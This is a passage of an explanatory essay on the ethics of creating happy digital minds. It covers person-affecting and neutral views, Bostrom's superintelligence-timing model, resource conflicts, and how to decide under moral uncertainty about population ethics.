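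Wanting an inhabited future is different from wanting as many inhabitants as possible. People who care about the survival of tigers want enough wild tigers for the species to be secure. Once there are enough, they have no similar reason to breed a million more. So someone who accepts neutrality can agree with Frick and prefer an inhabited future to an empty one, without preferring a trillion inhabitants to a billion.

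Whether Frick's reason favours Digital Added over Humans Only depends on whether digital minds would continue humanity. In both futures the 10 billion humans eventually die and no later human generations follow. If humanity is a biological species, it ends either way. If continuing humanity only requires having its capacities, digital minds that reason and make music could continue it. But then so could intelligent aliens who had never heard of us, and it would be odd to say that humanity survived because those aliens did.

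A better answer may be that humanity survives through inheritance. A language can outlive its original speakers because others learn it from them. Digital minds might similarly continue humanity if they remembered its history and took up its unfinished projects. Minds modelled on human brains would have a strong claim to be our successors, while equally happy minds that spent their lives in private bliss would have almost none.

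Someone could welcome digital minds as additional heirs to humanity but object if they took the place of future humans. If a museum lost a Vermeer and hung an equally beautiful new painting in its place, people who loved the Vermeer would still have lost something, and a person can value humanity in the same way. A wide person-affecting view can require replacing future humans with digital minds when the digital minds would be slightly happier, and Frick's reason could count against doing so.

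Suppose a million digital minds would be enough to keep humanity's languages, arts and sciences alive. A trillion would add variety and some protection against disasters, but hardly a million times as much of what Frick values. Copies of the same mind would add even less. His reason also does not support creating happy people on a distant planet if humanity is already secure here. It doesn't depend much on how happy the successors are, either. Taken alone, it might even favour keeping a miserable humanity going, so it has to be weighed against the suffering.

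### Complaints, gratitude and extinction

Pummer also accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, and denies that it comes from the happiness of possible people. Pummer's account relies on what individuals could say for or against an act from their own self-interested points of view. Like Thomas, Pummer distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that only permit it: complaints provide requiring reasons, and gratitude provides permitting ones. Pummer makes four claims:

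- We have a requiring reason not to create lives insofar as they contain suffering.
- We have no requiring reason to create lives insofar as they contain happiness.
- We have a permitting reason to create lives insofar as they contain more happiness than the alternative.
- If we create a happy person, we have a requiring reason to give that same person more happiness rather than less.

Thomas looks at how good each life is overall, but Pummer also counts the suffering within good lives. If the minds in Digital Added sometimes suffer, there are a trillion complaints against creating them. Their happiness counts in favour of creating them and can make it permissible despite those complaints, but Pummer thinks nobody would be wrong, unkind or irrational to ignore that happiness.

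Pummer imagines a woman who appears fully grown on an uninhabited planet, never feels pain or boredom, and is content with a short life. Pummer thinks it would be permissible to create her with 40 years of happiness even if we could instead create someone else with 60, because she would have nothing to complain about. Many people disagree, and Pummer suspects this is because such a person is hard to imagine. But developers might deliberately build digital minds like her, and Pummer's view would then allow them to choose a design with less happiness over one with more.

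Pummer's verdict changes if both people would also have six months of suffering. We must then create the one with 60 years of happiness, because the extra happiness weakens the complaint against creating that person. The same reasoning seems to apply if each would suffer for only a minute. A developer could therefore choose freely between two minds that would never suffer, but would have to build the happier one if each would be bored for a minute.

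On this account, the pressure to avoid extinction has to come from complaints. If a disaster kills everyone, everyone alive at the time has a complaint. If civilization collapses but some people survive, later generations may also have complaints, because they may suffer more than the different people who would otherwise have lived. So the pressure to prevent a collapse, unlike the pressure to prevent a sudden extinction, can grow with the size of the future population. A painless extinction that everyone chose would give nobody a complaint. Pummer sees no pressure to settle space if the only result would be more happiness, and would presumably say the same about filling data centres with happy minds.

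These priorities could be strange, because preventing a collapse that makes life somewhat harder for a trillion later people might matter more than preventing the sudden death of everyone alive today. Pummer could avoid this result by limiting how much small complaints add up, but doesn't specify the details of how to aggregate them.

In another of Pummer's cases, we can either save 100 existing people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy people. The expected number of new people is 100 billion. Pummer does not commit to multiplying probabilities by numbers of people in this way, but finds it plausible that we may create the new people and let the 100 die if success is very likely. So creating happy people might justify a serious loss to existing people, even if we have no duty to create them.

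Creating happy minds can also be part of a package that we have a duty to bring about. Suppose pressing a button would save a man called Fred from a broken toe, and would also create Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Pummer thinks we have to press it, even though Amy's suffering is worse than a broken toe, because her happiness justifies her suffering, which then no longer counts against helping Fred. By this reasoning, a small benefit to someone alive today could oblige us to create a trillion digital minds, although their happiness alone could not.

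### What people alive now could gain

Digital successors might benefit us just by outliving us. *Why We Should Create Artificial Offspring* (2018) argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because of the value of a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after our own. But one lasting civilization, whatever its size, would probably provide most of this benefit.

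A much larger benefit would be a longer life. Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He counts only the interests of existing people and sets aside digital minds with moral status. Someone who gives no weight to the happiness of new minds can therefore still accept any case he makes for superintelligence.

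Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medical advances keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of failure *x*, launching increases life expectancy if

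(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Waiting may be better than either option, because safety research could reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk falls by a constant proportion each year while people continue to die at the current rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year, the best wait is about nine years, by which time the risk is 19%. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months. In his more detailed models, safety research goes fastest just after capable systems become available, so he favours developing them quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

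These results change a lot if we count future lives. Suppose a successful launch also leads to 100 digital minds for every living human, as in Digital Added, and each mind lives for 1,400 years. Failure would prevent those lives, but waiting would not. The table applies Bostrom's simple calculation to this case, with and without later human generations.

| Whose lives count | Years per living human if nobody launches | Years per living human if a launch succeeds | Highest acceptable risk |
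|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| People alive now and the digital minds | 40 | 141,400 | 99.97% |
| The same, plus later human generations whom the minds would replace | 140,040 | 141,400 | About 1% |

Counting future lives can therefore make an immediate launch look even better or much worse, depending on who would live if nobody launched. The effect on timing is clearer. Including the digital minds in Bostrom's basic timing model, with a starting risk of 50%, raises the best wait from nine years to about 67. By then the risk would be only about 0.04%, but around four-fifths of the people alive today would have died. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that very long delays that reduced existential risk could be best from an impersonal perspective, which also counts possible future generations.

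In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations even though it could influence policy. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support particular policies. In a note introducing the online version, he adds that he had planned to cover the impersonal perspective too, but left it out to keep the paper from growing even longer. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still promoting them.

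Another objection applies even if only existing people count. Many of them want humanity to continue, and Bostrom's calculations leave this wish out. He considers people's concern for their relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want to hurry for their parents'. But Haggstrom points out that this covers only concern for people who are alive now. If someone's life goes worse when their deepest hopes for the future fail, extinction could harm existing people beyond the years of life they lose.

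Using average life expectancy also creates a problem. Bostrom says the risk in his model can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. At the 97% limit, the calculation therefore treats a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to a plan that will certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Many people would find the plan abhorrent because it sacrifices most people for the benefit of a few. But someone who shares Frick's concern for humanity might find the gamble worse, because under the plan 300 million out of 10 billion people would survive to carry humanity on.

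Haggstrom also thinks a launch should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Some critics add that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome. Technology that could keep people healthy for centuries could also make them suffer for that long, and including that possibility would lower the acceptable risk.

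Even if Bostrom is right, his argument only gives us a reason to want what superintelligence could do for us, whether or not it is conscious. He acknowledges that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source would make it reasonable to wait much longer for superintelligence. If the systems that cured ageing turned out to be thriving digital minds, his argument would give us no reason to be glad they were thriving.

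### The claims they would have on us

The same concern for existing people can count against creating digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom report Nicholas Agar's worry that beings with much greater potential for wellbeing would have a dominant claim on scarce resources. They explain how this could happen even if nobody accepted utilitarianism. Suppose a government fund pays each of 10 billion humans $10,000 a year. If a trillion digital minds become entitled to equal shares, everyone's payment falls to about $99 a year. A digital mind might need no more than that, but a human could starve. The digital minds would also have 99% of the votes, and could use them to change the tax system or property law.

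We could avoid this by limiting how fast digital minds reproduce or by giving humans special privileges. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such privileges could resemble past justifications for racial oppression. But limits on reproduction need not be discriminatory. If humans could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes, we would probably limit that too, or require people to show that they could support the children.

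They also think the conflict may be less severe than it appears. If digital minds made the economy vastly richer, humans could do very well with 0.01% of its resources and leave the rest to the minds. But that share would be hard to protect once humans were a small and comparatively slow minority. Agar's worry is therefore a strong reason to settle the rules before creating a large population of digital minds, but a weaker reason never to create one. Someone who accepts neutrality might still decide the risk isn't worth taking if the minds would do little for existing people.

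In *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, Conklin (2023) argues against creating super-beneficiaries on environmental grounds. Conklin grants that we may have some duty to create them, particularly if pleasure is what matters most, but argues that the danger to them and to humanity outweighs it. Computers need rare materials, use a lot of energy and wear out quickly. Creating ever more digital minds would deplete those materials and worsen climate change. The minds might then die because nobody could replace their hardware, or because floods and fires destroyed the power grid.

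Conklin bases this on a moderate form of anti-natalism, according to which humans should have fewer children until the population is sustainable. In *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomanski (2021) examines three arguments against creating potentially conscious AI and finds that each would also make human procreation at best morally problematic. Conklin accepts a similar conclusion about humans, at least for now, which makes the argument more consistent than some others.

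But a moderate anti-natalist wants only to reduce births, so the argument supports limiting the number of digital minds rather than banning them. It also depends heavily on current technology. Conklin doubts that recycling could keep up, partly because we struggle to recycle even glass, but a society that could build a trillion digital minds might be much better at recycling. And if digital minds become much cheaper to sustain than humans, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, a small digital population might do less environmental damage than the same number of humans. The argument is strongest against the rapid, unlimited growth that a duty to maximise pleasure could require, but someone who accepts neutrality already rejects that duty.

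### How much value do these reasons restore?

In Digital Added, neutrality leaves out 80 trillion points of welfare. Benefits to existing people could make up for some of this. If the minds enabled every human to live 35 times as long at the same quality, human welfare would rise by about 27 trillion points, a third of what neutrality leaves out. But this gain would stay the same if there were 10¹⁷ digital minds at 80 instead of a trillion, and it would then equal only about three millionths of their welfare. Pummer's permitting reasons get stronger as the number of happy minds increases, but they rest on the minds' welfare, and Pummer thinks we may ignore these reasons.

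If the systems running this future only behaved like thriving minds and felt nothing, they could still cure our diseases, and they would have no needs that competed with ours. We might even prefer them for the sake of people alive now. On Frick's view, we have some reason to want conscious successors if feeling and understanding are part of what makes humanity valuable, but a few million of them might be enough.

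## Deciding whether to create digital minds without knowing which view is right

Developers may have to decide whether to create digital minds long before philosophers agree on whether creating them is morally neutral. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a digest of Shulman and Bostrom's paper, gives a quick argument that we have at least some moral reason to create super-beneficiaries. Creating them is good in itself on some reasonable views and neutral on others, and we are not sure which views are right.

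The argument is most convincing for Digital Added, where no human loses anything. Suppose someone thinks the total view is 10% likely to be right, and otherwise believes that new good lives leave the world exactly as good as before. Given those beliefs, creating the minds has a 10% chance of adding 80 trillion points of value and no chance of making things worse. Creating them would still be the better bet if that chance were one in a million. The argument also works if neutrality is only a claim about duty. Neutrality would then permit us to create the minds or not, while total utilitarianism would require us to create them, so creating them is the only choice that both views permit.

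But Digital Added is bad on some credible views. If the critical level is 85, each mind at 80 makes the world five points worse. That alone is a weak reason against creating them, because someone would need 16 times as much credence in this view as in the total view to cancel the expected gain. A more serious problem is that any real project would probably create a few bad lives, which is forbidden on very hard views. And if the project makes existing people worse off, as in Digital at a Cost, it is no longer neutral on a view that counts only their welfare. We then have to weigh an unlikely but enormous gain against a likely but small loss, and the quick argument doesn't include a way to do that.

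The argument also runs into trouble if "neutral" means incomparable. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, suggest a way to handle theories that leave some options unranked. We fill in the gaps in every way that is consistent with the theory, and call one option better only if it comes out ahead every time. For a neutral range from 0 to 100, we can treat each level in the range as one way of filling in the gaps. At level 100, Digital Added is 20 trillion points worse than Humans Only. With 10% credence in the total view and 90% in the neutral range, the expected change in value at that level, in trillions, is

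0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 20 = −10

At level 0 it is +80, so neither future comes out better. Creating the minds comes out better at every level only if credence in the total view is above 20%. Uncertainty can therefore favour creating them even if the futures are incomparable, but a tiny credence in the total view is no longer enough.

If the neutral range has no upper limit, even 99% credence in the total view is not enough, because at level 10,000 the other 1% outweighs it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a similar problem, in which someone has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a theory on which different people's welfare can't be compared. This person might then be unable to conclude that saving a hundred lives is better than preventing a stranger's headache. The proposed solution is to rescale the two theories so that their values are equally spread out, in which case the 99.99%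 credence in utilitarianism determines the verdict. The choice of scale matters just as much when every theory gives a complete ranking.

### Expected moral value

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, consider several ways to choose under moral uncertainty. One is to follow whichever theory is true, which doesn't help if we don't know which one it is. Another is to follow a theory we fully believe, but someone who is seriously uncertain may not have one.

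Another option is to follow the theory we think most likely. If that theory has only 10% of our credence, this can mean choosing something we are 90% sure is much worse. The choice of theory also depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the total view and 12% in each of Thornley's five families of person-affecting views. The total view is the most likely theory if we count the families separately, but a person-affecting view is if we count them as one.

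Greaves and Ord find it more plausible to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and maximise expected moral value:

expected moral value of an option = sum over theories of (credence in the theory × value of the option on that theory)

Suppose an agent in Digital at a Cost has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in a view that counts only existing humans. The new minds' 90 trillion points of welfare count only on the total view, so they add 9 trillion in expectation. The humans' loss of 10 billion points counts on both views. The expected gain is 900 times the loss, so creating the minds has the higher expected moral value even though the agent is 90% sure it makes things worse. Creating them keeps the higher expected value until credence in the total view falls to about one in 9,000. At 10% credence, the expected gain would outweigh even the loss of all 800 billion points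 of the humans' welfare.

On the total view, the stakes grow with every mind we could create, whereas a view that counts only existing humans limits them to what 10 billion people can gain or lose. If enough people are at stake, the option that the total view favours therefore has the higher expected moral value, given any nonzero credence in that view. Greaves and Ord show that this holds when the total view is weighed against a wide range of theories, including average and variable-value views.

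One of their cases resembles Digital at a Cost. Suppose people give up 10% of their quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The gain on the total view is 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour settlement. In a more modest case, everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, this ratio is 99 to 1, and a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to favour the sacrifice.

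Their third case adds one person whose life is good but below average. The average view counts this as bad, but less bad the larger the existing population is, while the total view counts it as equally good whatever the population's size. Someone who divides their credence between the two views will therefore act more like a totalist when the population is large, which is the opposite of what variable-value theorists wanted.

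A theory can counter this dominance if the badness it assigns to adding minds also grows without limit, as it does on some critical-level views. Greaves and Ord explain that several critical-level theories combine into one, whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by credence. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to the total view, which has a critical level of zero, and 10% to a view with a critical level of 200. The combined level is 100, so adding minds with a welfare of 90 is bad, and adding more of them is worse.

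Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that asymmetric views are also unbounded. Suppose we replace the 90% credence in the humans-only view with 90% in a very hard asymmetric view that adds up the bad lives. If each new mind has a life at either 80 or −50, the project has positive expected moral value only if fewer than about 14% of the minds have bad lives. On the total view alone, the limit is about 61%. Neither limit depends on the number of minds, because the total good and the total bad both grow in proportion to it.

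### Putting theories on one scale

All these calculations assume that a point of welfare for an existing human is worth the same on each theory. Greaves and Ord consider this natural for the total view and a view that counts only existing people, since the two seem to agree about what welfare is worth but disagree about whose welfare counts. But the theories themselves have no shared unit. If a human's point were worth more than about 1,000 times as much on the humans-only view as on the total view, the humans-only view would determine the answer in the example instead.

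We could instead give each theory equal influence by setting its best available option at 1 and its worst at 0. In a choice between Humans Only and Digital at a Cost, Humans Only scores 0.9 and Digital at a Cost 0.1. When there are only two options, this method always picks the one favored by the theory with more credence, however much is at stake on the other theory. The scale also changes when a new option is better than a theory's current best or worse than its current worst.

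Using the best and worst possible futures would avoid that, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find the results absurd. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the weight of theories with no upper limit on value to less than a billionth of what it had been. The total view would similarly lose influence over whether to create a trillion digital minds if we learned that far more were possible.

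Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible to equalize how widely each theory's values vary across a broad set of outcomes. They also discuss a method that compares theories in pairs, looking for cases where the two agree. Both methods give unbounded theories more weight, but they can favour different plans. In one example, a cautious plan has a 90% chance of a pleasant but limited utopia, and an ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. Equalizing the variation slightly favours the cautious plan, while the pairwise method strongly favours the ambitious one. Greaves and Ord similarly conclude that the total view may or may not dominate in practice under methods designed to give theories equal influence.

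Some choices do not fit the formula. Greaves and Ord set aside theories that treat some outcomes as incomparable or rank them in a circle, and Thomas explains why it is hard to reconcile the procreative asymmetry with expected value theory. The example above gives little guidance to someone whose main alternative to the total view is one of these theories.

### Ways to limit the dominance

Readers may take this as a reason to reject expected moral value. Greaves and Ord do not think that reaction is unreasonable. A tiny credence that it is wonderful to set cats on fire should not control what we do. They also discuss Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed man promises to use secret powers to give you any reward you like if you hand over your wallet. However unlikely he is to deliver, a large enough reward would give handing it over the higher expected value.

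But it is sensible to insure a house even though it probably won't burn down. Greaves and Ord argue that an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total view or critical-level views, which makes decisions like space settlement more like buying insurance than like the mugging. The same goes for Digital at a Cost, since 1% is 90 times the credence required. The method is much less attractive when the new lives are barely good. At 10% credence in the total view, it would favour lowering the welfare of all 10 billion humans from 80 to 1 in order to create 8 trillion digital minds with a welfare of 1. With enough minds, any credence above zero would be enough to favour such a trade, and Greaves and Ord suspect that this result is closer to the mugging.

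We could avoid the dominance by dividing resources among the views in proportion to our credence in each. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that philanthropists already use something like this approach to distribute billions of dollars. In our example, a tenth of the resources would go to creating digital minds. If the project scales evenly, this would create 100 billion minds, and each human would lose 0.1 points. But this approach does not help with decisions that we cannot divide, such as whether to permit digital minds at all.

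Bostrom (2009) suggests imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and we do what they decide. Bostrom presents this as a metaphor that seems roughly right, not as an exact theory. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes the most promising version as one that uses proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under this rule, if the delegates made no deal, Digital at a Cost would have a 10% chance of beating Humans Only.

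The delegates could do better by bargaining. Suppose that in Digital Better each digital mind gives up a hundredth of a point and the humans receive the total. If welfare can move between them one for one, every human rises to 81 and every mind falls to 89.99. The delegates who count only existing humans prefer this to all five test futures, and the totalists consider it as good as Digital Better. The deal is possible because the totalists care a great deal about the minds, while the other delegates care only about the humans.

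### Dividing resources between humans and digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise of this kind for a world with super-beneficiaries. They compare three policies.

| Policy | Humans' share of resources | Super-beneficiaries' share | On the total utilitarian view | From an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Loses nearly all the possible value | Best |
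| B | 0% | 100% | Best | Disastrous |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps over 90% as good as A |

Policy C does well on the total view because humans take only a tiny share of resources. It is also good for humans because the economy could become much larger. If it grew ten-million-fold, 0.01% of it would be a thousand times everything humanity has today, and extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think it is worth making both A and B less likely in order to make C more likely. This would guard against moral error and reduce conflict between people with different values.

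Maximising expected moral value does not reliably support this compromise. Suppose policy B would support a quadrillion minds at 80. Giving them the 0.01% of resources reserved for humans would add 8 trillion points of welfare. Weighted by 10% credence in the total view, that is 800 billion, which equals the entire welfare of 10 billion humans at 80. With any more minds, maximising expected value would mean taking the humans' share as well. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to this result, but they find it more plausible to set aside something for existing humans. Dividing resources by credence would reserve too much for humans, since someone with 90% credence in the humans-only view would set aside 90% for people who could live almost as well on far less.

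A hard view permits policy C if the alternative is today's economy without digital minds, because existing humans would be much better off under C. A hard view that requires us to do what is best for existing humans may also require C. But if policy A is available, humans are worse off under C than under A, and the minds' happiness cannot make up for that. A hard view therefore permits C only if humans could not have the wealth without creating the digital minds or without giving them most of it.

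On very hard views, we must also consider the bad lives. Suppose C raises each of 10 billion humans by 20 points, and the view lets us weigh that gain against new misery. The total gain of 200 billion points would offset 4 billion minds at −50. That is one mind in 250 if there are a trillion minds, but only one in 25 million if there are 10¹⁷. Because the humans' gain does not grow with the digital population, a larger population requires a lower chance of misery for each mind. Shulman and Bostrom want any compromise to include measures against extreme misery, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off.

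The compromise also has to last once the minds exist, when they may ask why they should leave anything to humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy minds who want to uphold the agreement. They recognize that designing a mind to consent to your terms may be objectionable, as designing a child to do so might be. Unlike parents, though, developers probably cannot create a digital mind without shaping what it wants.

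### Waiting before creating any

The philosopher Bradford Saad, who co-wrote the expert survey, thinks we should try to prevent the creation of digital minds for now. In *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, Saad distinguishes this aim from protecting digital minds and from integrating them into society. Much of the case for prevention concerns how we would treat digital minds. People currently show little moral concern for them, and even those who want to treat them well don't know what is good for them. Safety measures could also conflict with the minds' interests. Saad therefore thinks we should work out how to align AI systems with human values before we create digital minds.

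A reader objected that if good and bad experiences are equally likely, we should be indifferent to creating digital minds, and if good ones are more likely, waiting is a moral waste. The experts in the survey were divided on how such lives would go, but Saad would still wait even if the minds' experiences were good overall. One reason is that Saad gives more weight to preventing harm than to promoting good, but does not accept the extreme view that only suffering matters. Another is that we could wrong digital minds without affecting how they feel, for instance by violating their rights.

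Saad's remaining reason for waiting is meant for people who think we have strong reasons to create happy minds. They should care far more about the effect on the long-run future than about a few years without digital minds. Minds created just before civilization goes badly wrong may be harmed in the disaster, and we can still create nearly all of the possible good lives if we wait until we are better prepared.

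Bostrom (2003) supports this with numbers in *Astronomical Waste*. If we could eventually fill our local supercluster of galaxies with simulated human lives, each second of delay would lose the potential for about 10²⁹ of them. Even so, because the galaxies will last for billions of years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a ten-year delay is worthwhile on the total view if it improves the chance of a good long-term future by one in 100 million.

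If new good lives have no value, the absence of digital minds during the delay is no loss. Existing people could still lose a great deal if the delay also held back medicine. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Saad's proposal targets the creation of digital minds, so in principle we could keep developing AI that is not conscious. But if nobody can tell which systems are conscious, a ban might hold back useful AI too, and on a person-affecting view, any resulting deaths would count against it. The ban might also have little effect on the number of digital minds, because developers could move to other countries or hide the signs of consciousness.

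In *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, Saad favours a temporary ban over a permanent one and discusses conditions that might end it. These could include reliable ways to monitor digital minds' welfare, institutions to protect their basic interests, or good evidence that their lives would be positive in expectation. Saad does not settle on a particular set of conditions, and warns that some may be hard to define precisely enough for governments to use.

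The conditions for lifting the ban matter most on the total view, because conditions that nobody can meet would make it permanent. Even a small increase in the chance of a permanent ban would be worse than a very long delay. Someone who is neutral about creating happy minds would not worry about this for the minds' sake, and could set much stricter conditions.
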